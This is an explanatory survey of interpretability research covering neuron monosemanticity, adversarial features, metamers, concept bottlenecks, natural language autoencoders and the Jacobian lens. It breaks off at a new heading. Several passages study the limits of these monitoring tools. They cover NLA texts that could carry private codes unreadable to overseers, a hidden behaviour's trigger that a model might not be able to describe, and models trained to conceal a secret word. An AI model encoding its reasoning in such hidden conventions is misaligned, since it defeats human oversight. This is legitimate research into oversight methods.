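In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the search for hidden features had started from a mistake he had helped to make. He co-wrote a 2020 article that used a neuron for both cats and cars in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. In another part of the network, a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs, as though stored there for later layers to pick out. When Cammarata re-examined the network, he found that no later neuron picks it out.

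Cammarata's best evidence is an experiment on the same network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense to researchers. He retrained it with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If strange neurons arose because networks lacked the room to represent unrelated things separately, the small versions should have had the strangest ones. Instead, they had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car.

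His evidence from language models is more preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks many apparent mixtures arose step by step during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

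That story is plausible, but it also shows how loosely "one main job" can be interpreted, since somebody who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably count two. Cammarata admits that the percentage depends on where one draws such lines and on how weak an activation one counts. Some mixtures also appear in ResNet-50, a later design than InceptionV1. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found there in 2024, including one for lipstick and wild boars and one for hedge mazes and toy terriers. The age of the architecture therefore can't explain all such mixtures, although some shared shape or texture might.

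Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report tests that depend less on anyone's idea of what counts as a single job for a neuron. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

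Those numbers come from one model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person who could read every neuron in the largest model would therefore still have to read about 286,000 of them to follow one token, though this isn't evidence that the neurons are mixed.

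### What a neuron adds to the output

Most earlier work judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at the neuron's output instead. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they explain that a neuron in the layers they studied multiplies one fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

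One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", which is the name of the Gospel's author and the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper. A description of when the neuron is active, produced by a widely used automated method, doesn't mention the name.

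Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact. So facts are encoded across many neurons, much as Hinton described, and the parts of that code seem to be interpretable.

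Their result is narrower than the claim that each neuron represents one concept, because a neuron that adds different concepts on different occasions would also pass the test. The result also depends on the J-lens, a method that estimates which later words a pattern of activations makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions in the text can corrupt its readings. The method also can't identify concepts that have no words for them, because it describes outputs in words.

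The dispute may be partly about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greatest, but not in the neurons that write to it. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This would explain why Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computations as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. It doesn't explain the result for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, where *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, give fuller and more understandable explanations than neurons.

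Other researchers were unimpressed by the larger claims. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes three reactions from a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated researchers' understanding of the best models at less than 0.01%. Neurons look like much better units than they did in 2023. But even if Cammarata is right about all of them and the code is tidy, it can still represent distinctions that people don't make.

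### Patterns that predict the class but that people can't see

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found such distinctions in image classifiers. Their experiment, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, went like this:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until a trained network predicts "cat". To a person the picture still shows a dog.
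3. Label the picture "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the pictures in the new training set are mislabelled and couldn't teach anyone what a cat looks like. The network trained on them classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so going by the visible object would always give the wrong answer, but the network still scored 43.7%.

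The faint changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and help to predict the class. The network's output for "cat" is a single number with a plain English label, but some of the patterns that raise that number are ones no person has ever noticed in a cat.

The result doesn't cover every picture that fools a network. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed small changes to pictures that made a network give wrong answers. A new network trained on the changed pictures learned nothing useful, so these wrong answers are simply errors and don't reflect a concept.

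The patterns may be faint rather than alien to people, since a network receives the exact value of every pixel and an eye does not. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and found that the changes pushed their answers in the same direction as the networks'. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to choose which of two barely altered pictures looked more like, for example, a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. These results show that people have some sensitivity to the patterns, but the effects are small, and people do not use the patterns to recognise cats.

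### Texture and shape

Other differences concern things that people see perfectly well. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to choose one of 16 classes. The measure was

shape bias = answers that match the shape / answers that match the shape or the texture

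When tested on images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, people had a shape bias of 96%, meaning that 96% of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape. The figure was 22% for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's ordinary photographs, so it usually answered "elephant" when shown a cat with an elephant's skin. Someone told that this network had recognised an elephant would misunderstand what it had detected.

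But the bias toward texture comes more from the training than from the network. Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81% by retraining it on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Katherine Hermann and colleagues found in 2020 that simpler changes, such as altering the colours of training pictures, also reduced the preference for texture. In 2023 Google's ViT-22B, a much larger network, reached a shape bias of 87%.

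Tom Burgert and colleagues also criticized the test itself in 2025, arguing that a forced choice between conflicting clues doesn't measure how much a network relies on either. They instead removed shape, texture or colour from pictures, one at a time, and measured how much performance fell. By this measure, the older networks relied mostly on local shape, meaning small contours rather than the outline of the whole object. That still differs from how people see, but it is no longer safe to summarize the difference as networks using texture and people using shape.

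### Pictures that are the same to a network

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour. Vision scientists call such lights metamers and use them to find out which differences the eye discards. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks that recognise pictures or spoken words. They started from noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural picture or sound, and the network gave both the same label. They then asked people to identify the adjusted pictures and sounds.

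People could often recognise metamers from early layers. Metamers from late layers usually looked or sounded like noise to people, even though the network classified them the same way as the originals. People identified these about as often as they would by guessing, which is one time in 16 for the pictures and one in 793 for the words.

Reducing texture bias didn't solve the problem. Training the networks to resist small adversarial changes helped considerably, but people still recognised the metamers less well than natural pictures and sounds. Other networks usually failed to recognise them too, so much of the difference from human concepts consists of quirks that each network acquired separately. If all networks shared a non-human concept of a dog, a dog metamer made from one network should be recognisable to the others.

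### Which similarities count most

A network may draw the same distinctions as people but give them different weight. Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, on a test of picking the odd one out of three pictures of objects. They used about 4.7 million human choices. For the network, they took 20 million sets of three pictures, calculated which two in each set had the most similar representations, and counted the third as its choice.

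They then looked for a short list of dimensions, such as how animal-like or how round an object is, that could reproduce each set of choices. They found about 70 each for people and the network. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being food or a tool, while the network's were mostly visual. Some of the network's dimensions had an obvious label, but the label could mislead. One seemed to stand for animals, yet many animals scored low on it and some things that weren't animals scored high. The annotators of BERT's neurons made the same mistake.

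*Abstraction Alignment*, by Angie Boggust and colleagues (2025), compares how people and models arrange concepts in relation to each other. Their method starts from a hierarchy that people have written down, in which oaks and maples are trees, for example. It adds the model's probabilities for the specific classes to get its probabilities for the broader ones, and checks how much of its uncertainty disappears. Uncertainty is the entropy

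H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose one model gives oak and maple a probability of 50% each, and another gives oak and bus 50% each. Both predictions have an entropy of 1 bit. If the classes are grouped into broader categories such as tree and vehicle, the first model gives tree a probability of 100%, so its entropy falls to 0, while the second model's entropy stays at 1 bit. An accuracy score would treat the two models alike, even though only the first model's mistakes follow the way people group concepts.

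A mismatch can also come from a flaw in the human hierarchy, and experts who used the method found possible improvements to such hierarchies. Medical codes, for instance, are a formal system written by a committee, and doctors may not group diseases in quite the same way.

### How language models describe abstract words

Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts may be closer to ours. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested this with abstract words such as "justice", which don't refer to anything we can point at. People explain such words partly through experience. "Art", for instance, may bring to mind a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe.

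The researchers asked 21 language models to write down whatever properties or situations a word brought to mind, as earlier studies had asked people to do. Each model listed four properties for each of 293 nouns and repeated the task ten times. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and mere association with other words. The researchers then correlated the models' use of each category with people's, word by word.

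The best model had a correlation of 0.38 with people, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 235 words and different categories, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.92. The models relied more on word association than people did and wrote less about emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

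The models were closer to people when they rated words on dimensions that the researchers named, such as colour or taste. The best came within about 0.1 of the human level. Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find features that track some of these dimensions in two Gemma 3 models. The models therefore seem to represent the distinctions that people make, but don't use them as people do when describing a word freely.

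The gap in free description may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The human figure of 0.97 comes from comparing group averages, which remove individual quirks. Running one model ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking a group, and a single person might also match the group poorly. But this doesn't easily explain why models from different companies agreed with each other more than with people.

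### Differences that may come from the test

In a 2020 article, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that to show that people and machines have different concepts, researchers must give them comparable limits and instructions. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do under particular conditions. A person with a blurred view of a picture may fail to name the object in it but still know what that kind of object is.

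He and Zhenglong Zhou had shown in 2019 how much the question can matter. They took patterns that look meaningless to most people but that networks confidently label as objects, and asked people which label a machine would choose, rather than what the patterns showed. Nearly everyone did better than chance. Similarly, the models in Chlapanis and colleagues' study came much closer to people once the question named the right dimension.

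The objection applies most strongly to the odd-one-out study. People who see a hammer, a saw and a banana know what the objects are for, and will probably use that knowledge to choose. VGG-16 didn't perform the task. The study compared its activations directly, weighting every unit equally, and a different weighting might have matched people's choices more closely. The objection also applies to some extent to the invisible patterns, since those may reflect the limits of human eyesight as much as the limits of human concepts. Similarly, a doctor might need a stethoscope to hear a faint heart murmur but would understand it once she heard it.

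The metamers are harder to explain away, because people can see and hear them clearly and were simply asked what the picture or sound was. Different instructions might have raised the scores, as they did for Zhou and Firestone, but guessing that a machine would call some noise a dog is not the same as seeing a dog in it. The comparison runs in only one direction, because nobody can record a whole human brain and search for a picture that produces the same activity. There is therefore no way yet to find out how a network would respond to the human equivalents.

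## The view that human words are enough to describe models

People who think human words are enough to describe models point out that a concept can lack a name and still be easy to describe, because speakers can combine a limited stock of words into any number of descriptions. For example, the shimmering column of sunlight on rippling water has no good name, but Olah and colleagues needed only a phrase to describe it. On this view, explaining a network's representations means translating them into human words.

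The view is worth testing if it means that a description in ordinary words can tell people what a representation stands for and how it affects the output. A weaker version, that words can report a model's activations, is true but useless. "The first unit is 4 and the second is 2" correctly describes the activations of the two-unit braking network, but a driver learns nothing from it unless she also knows how the units encode speed and wetness.

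### Testing for a concept that people have chosen

Starting with a human concept is easiest. Been Kim had earlier argued for prototypes and criticisms. In 2018 she and her colleagues introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures whether a concept that a person chooses, such as stripes, affects a network's score for a class, such as "zebra".

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and a set of random pictures.
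2. Record the network's activations for both sets at one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The concept's direction v is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the concept pictures.
3. For each zebra picture x, calculate how fast the "zebra" score would rise if the activations moved in that direction.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it would rise.

In symbols,

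S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = share of the class's inputs with S(x) > 0

Here a(x) is the list of activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns activations into a class score.

The two-unit braking network has activations (3, 3) for a car at speed 3 on a dry road and (4, 2) on a wet one. If the wet and dry examples cover the same speeds, the direction for wetness is (1, −1). Moving the activations one unit in that direction adds 18 to the predicted distance at speed 3 and adds 2 at speed 1. The effect is positive for every moving car, so the TCAV score is 1.

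If every wet example is a car at speed 1 and every dry example a car at speed 3, the fitted direction becomes (−1, −3), which mixes wetness with slowness. Under TCAV, wetness would then appear to shorten the braking distance of every car slower than speed 4. Kim and colleagues guarded against meaningless directions by repeating the test with different random pictures, but this repetition doesn't reveal a second feature that all the concept pictures share.

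TCAV also can't find a concept that nobody thought to test. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues automated the choice of concepts by cutting pictures into patches and grouping patches with similar activations. Sparse autoencoders go further by finding directions before anyone names them. Researchers who study language models rarely calculate TCAV scores now, but they still fit directions to examples, as they did to find a direction for refusal.

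### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model has to use human concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described the modern form in 2020:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, predicts a list of named concepts ĉ from the input. The second part, f, makes the prediction ŷ from that list alone. A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might first estimate the size of any bone spurs and how much the joint has narrowed. A doctor who disagrees with one of these estimates can correct it and see how the grade changes.

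However, a number can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a braking network has a single concept, "wet road", and gives it a probability of 0.91 when the car is at speed 1, 0.92 at speed 2 and 0.93 at speed 3. A driver would read all three as "almost certainly wet", while the second part of the network uses the last digit as the speed. The predictions would be good, but the explanation would leave out the main reason for them. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that information does leak through the probabilities in this way.

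Rounding every concept to yes or no stops this leak, but it makes the model less accurate if the named concepts leave out something useful. In 2022 Marton Havasi and colleagues gave the extra information a separate channel, so the model no longer had to encode it under the named concepts. Steerling-8B, the language model that reports which concepts contributed to a passage, uses unlabelled concepts and a remainder in a similar way. Other researchers have lengthened the list of concepts. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues had a language model propose them, so people no longer had to label every picture.

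All of these models use a fixed list, however long. If they leave something out, the list may just have been too short. Testing whether language is enough requires a method that can produce whole sentences.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published such a method in May 2026. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. A verbalizer receives one activation vector h from the model under study and writes a short text z about it. A reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes

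L = average of |h − AR(z)|²

as small as possible, where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output this average, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes the activation in place of a word's embedding. Untrained copies had never received an activation there and wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude to list the four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from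 the summaries. This initial training alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

In the main training, the verbalizer wrote several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning favoured those from which the reconstructor came closest to the original activation. The reconstructor learned from the same texts. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

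One text concerned a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 had started the second, the text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the text with a mouse and its carrots with cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended.

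In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's texts repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A researcher working from a fixed list of concepts might never have thought to include "this user is really Russian".

### What a good reconstruction proves

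In its announcement *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic says it counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This is a practical choice, since nobody has a correct description to compare the explanation with, but it doesn't directly test whether the explanation is true.

The two-unit braking network shows the gap. Take four cars, at speeds 1 and 3 on dry and wet roads, with activations (1, 1), (3, 3), (2, 0) and (4, 2). (Real NLAs first scale every activation to the same length, which we can ignore here.) The best possible scores are:

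| What the text reveals | FVE |
|---|---|
| Speed and road | 1 |
| Speed only | 0.8 |
| Road only | 0.2 |

A text that never mentions the road can therefore score 0.8, even though a wet road doubles the braking distance. The score depends on how much the activations vary with a fact, which may be only weakly related to how much the fact affects the output.

The words could also be wrong. If the verbalizer wrote "wet road" for every fast car and "dry road" for every slow one, the reconstructor would learn the code and the score would still be 0.8. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that this problem applies to any NLA. If we relabel an NLA's texts consistently and have the reconstructor undo the relabelling first, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the new texts at face value gets different claims. So no reconstruction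 score can guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires readable or relevant text. They checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the information did not lie in odd choices of words. Denamganaï tested whether a reconstructor from another family of NLAs could use the texts equally well. It could for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, but not always for Gemma-3-12B, whose NLA seems to have developed some private conventions.

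The objection in Šekrst and Geld (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, holds even if every word has its ordinary meaning. They imagine a text which claims that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second claim is what a reader wants to know, but the reconstructor may not use it, so it could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

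A text can even rebuild an activation without describing it. The reconstructor is built from the early layers of the model under study, so if the text quoted the original input, the reconstructor could repeat much of the original computation. The text would then explain by example and leave the interpretation to the reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find some quotation, but the texts are shorter than most of the inputs, so they cannot copy those inputs in full.

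*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, shows how much a natural language autoencoder (NLA) depends on its warm start. An NLA trained on deliberately implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, although fewer than 1% of its final statements were plausible. The normal NLA produced a larger share of plausible statements, but that share fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

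The experiments with edited texts are better evidence than the score, because they test a text's content against the model's behaviour. In one, the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in texts about even numbers, and Claude then chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the activation affects the choice, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards, since a plain representation of the instructions would react the same way. Their objection is fair, but even "something about even numbers being rewarded" would be a useful translation.

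### Invented details

NLAs often get the subject right but the details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that claims recurring at several positions in the input were more likely to be true. They advise reading the texts for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

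The advice is harder to follow for claims about what the model was computing, where it matters most. A reader can check a claim about a passage against the passage, but has no such record of the computation. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, even though deleting a true claim from a text usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) got a worse result in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and a language model judged 76% to 93% of the claims to be contradicted or unsupported by the input. When they trained NLAs of their own, invented claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. In one input, Jonn Hart was a stage name and the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's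 text was about somebody's real full name, but the names it gave were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Yet the same texts were informative enough for a language model that saw only the text to pick the true continuation of the input from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Some unsupported claims may also be harmless, because a model that predicts text can represent a name that it expects to come next but that isn't yet in the input.

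Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Suppose an activation could equally well point north, south, east or west, and a text rules out north and south. The average of the remaining two directions is still zero, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the text gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the text to remove the noise. Ruling out north then helps whenever the noisy copy could be mistaken for one that points north. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in invented claims.

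Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a more direct remedy. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used a language model to reward true claims about the input and penalize false ones. The texts became more accurate, but applying the same rewards and penalties throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

### Can readers learn something from the texts?

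The best result for NLAs concerns information that a model has but doesn't report well. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the native language of someone writing an essay in English, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. They worded the questions in 32 ways and gave the model either the document or NLA texts about its activations while it read the document. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the NLA texts.

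This supports the translation view in one respect. "The writer's first language is Japanese" is an ordinary sentence, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at answering questions about such facts from the document alone. So a model's failure to report something is poor evidence that words for it don't exist.

Tests with secret words also support this view. Researchers trained language models to hint at a word such as "moon" without ever using it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs built for the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Since the models avoid using the word, this is some evidence against the charge that such methods only rewrite the input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's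 activations from the trained model's and had an NLA describe the difference, which recovered the secret for most of the models.

NLAs do much worse when the reader needs precision. Denamganaï took real conversations and wrote a true account of each, along with similar accounts containing one or two false claims. A language model then had to find the true account using the NLA's text. On a scale where 0% means the text helped no more than a text about another conversation and 100% means a perfect ranking, the gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It was 92% to 100% when the language model used the conversation itself. The NLA texts were far better at showing which of several different conversations an activation came from.

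Another of Denamganaï's tests asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple linear classifier could detect this from the activations, but the NLA's texts never mentioned the hint. The missing idea was easy to put into English, so the failure came from the NLA. In Bazzani and Mossing's test with hints, more training didn't help, but they think the activations may not have contained much of the information.

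They also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. References to a book's period and to plausible steps in a mathematical problem became more common early in training and then less common, even as reconstruction kept improving. If a text has limited space, a detail that helps rebuild the vector can take the place of one that a person would rather have.

### The Jacobian lens

A second method from Anthropic gives up sentences and reads single words directly from the activations. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens (the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons) in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. The one used here records how much each number in a model's last layer would change if a number in an earlier layer rose slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables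 over a thousand texts and over all the current and later positions in each:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the model's table for turning its last layer into a score for each token, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Like the tangent for the braking model, this method uses slopes, but it averages them over many contexts, which removes effects specific to one text.

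Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The word therefore described an intermediate step that the model was using.

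There are more word directions than dimensions, so a mixture of unlimited word directions might rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the word-linked space, or J-space, as what a small number of word directions can rebuild, usually at most 25. J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The often repeated figure of a tenth is therefore a maximum that depends on how many word directions the researchers allow.

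A part of a representation that accounts for little of the variance can have a large effect, as in the wet road example. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of various concepts into a part inside the word-linked space, which accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice. Swapping only the word-linked part put the replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the other part, scaled to the same size.

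Anthropic invited outside comments on the paper, and one reviewer's team repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with broadly similar results. The team needed only 25 short texts to calculate the average slopes. The reviewer considered the lens good for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, because it will miss some concepts and produce false alarms.

### Does the rest lack words?

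The lens can miss something that words can describe, so it doesn't follow that 90% or more of what a language model represents is beyond words. In one example from the paper, Claude continued a passage with lines of equal length and broke the lines in about the right place. It must have kept track of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

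The count that controlled the line breaks was therefore outside the word-linked space, yet "about 46 characters so far" describes it well. Much of the other material outside the space also seems to be routine bookkeeping, such as grammar, and linguists have long had words for most of that.

The lens is also limited to naming single tokens. It can show "prompt" and "injection" but not "prompt injection", so the reader has to put them together. The reviewer's team noticed that Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. Phrases meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared when the model read ambiguous lines, and suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. This preliminary result suggests that a lens with a richer vocabulary would find more. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives directions for longer phrases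 and tests which ones fit an activation best.

High NLA scores don't show what the remainder contains. The reconstructor can fill in much that the text only hints at, so an FVE of 0.8 doesn't mean that words describe 80% of an activation. The missing 20% to 40% may still be describable, since the texts are short and the verbalizer is imperfect, though a complete description might be too long to replace a word.

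Some of the remainder may be beyond these methods. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found lists of words they couldn't interpret, and they don't know whether these were noise, concepts without a single-token name or something people had failed to recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model might use "unverbalizable" information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, that it can't describe. But a person who found the trigger by other means could probably describe it, so this would be a limit on asking models to translate themselves.

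The strongest candidates for concepts that humans have no words for come from image classifiers, and neither method has helped much with these. A network that recognises cats partly by patterns invisible to people can't write about those patterns, and the only words it outputs are the names of its classes.

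## The view that new words are needed

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for a machine's unfamiliar concepts, as they do for other new things. A neologism is a new word for a concept that existing words don't capture. It may name a machine concept that people want to learn or a human concept that they want to teach to a machine.

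Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume, without trying to prove it, that humans and machines have partly different sets of concepts. Their best-known example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won. The researchers think the program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that no human had noticed. They suspect that even concepts that seem shared would differ on closer inspection.

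If so, familiar labels are risky. In 2017 OpenAI described a unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to whatever they mean by sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would add a small m, for machine, to remind readers that the machine's concept may differ from their own. The people who labelled BERT's units made the kind of mistake the m is meant to prevent. But the new label still contains the word "sentiment", and none of Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's experiments tests whether such labels make researchers more careful.

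Supporters of new words also think that words settle at a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely come up, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. Successful coinages such as "doomscroll" lie in between. Similarly, a list of every calculation in a network is too detailed to be useful, and saying that a chess program will give up pieces for a better position is too vague to predict its moves. Words also combine. English speakers who have "house" can form "houseboat" and "courthouse", and someone with a word for a machine's concept of a good answer could ask for an answer that is good in that sense but short.

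### Would a description or a complete map do instead?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim grant that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept, but they argue that the description could be so long that nobody would want to use it. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one.

This makes the disagreement much narrower than the title of Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's paper suggests. Defenders of the existing vocabulary say that a description in existing words exists, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that repeating it is impractical. Both can be right, as with Goodman's "grue", a neologism that philosophers find handy and that he defined in a sentence of ordinary English.

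People learn a new word from a definition or from examples. If a definition in existing words is good enough, those words were already enough for understanding, and the new word is an abbreviation. Abbreviations can be very useful. Chess players say "fork" when one piece attacks two others at once, and the word lets them think about longer plans. If no definition is good enough, the learner depends on examples, and examples don't show which of their features matter. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it. They add, following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that people can only learn concepts slightly beyond what they already know.

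Other researchers hope to map all of a network's features and the circuits that connect them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that this won't scale to large models, and that biologists have a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* but still don't understand the worm. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a wiring diagram doesn't record what each neuron is doing at a given moment, whereas researchers can read and change every activation in an artificial network. The argument about scale is stronger, since even the neurons that matter for a single token can be far too many for a person to examine. Mapping a network is also compatible with developing a new vocabulary, since whoever labels the map has to decide whether English words fit.

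### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

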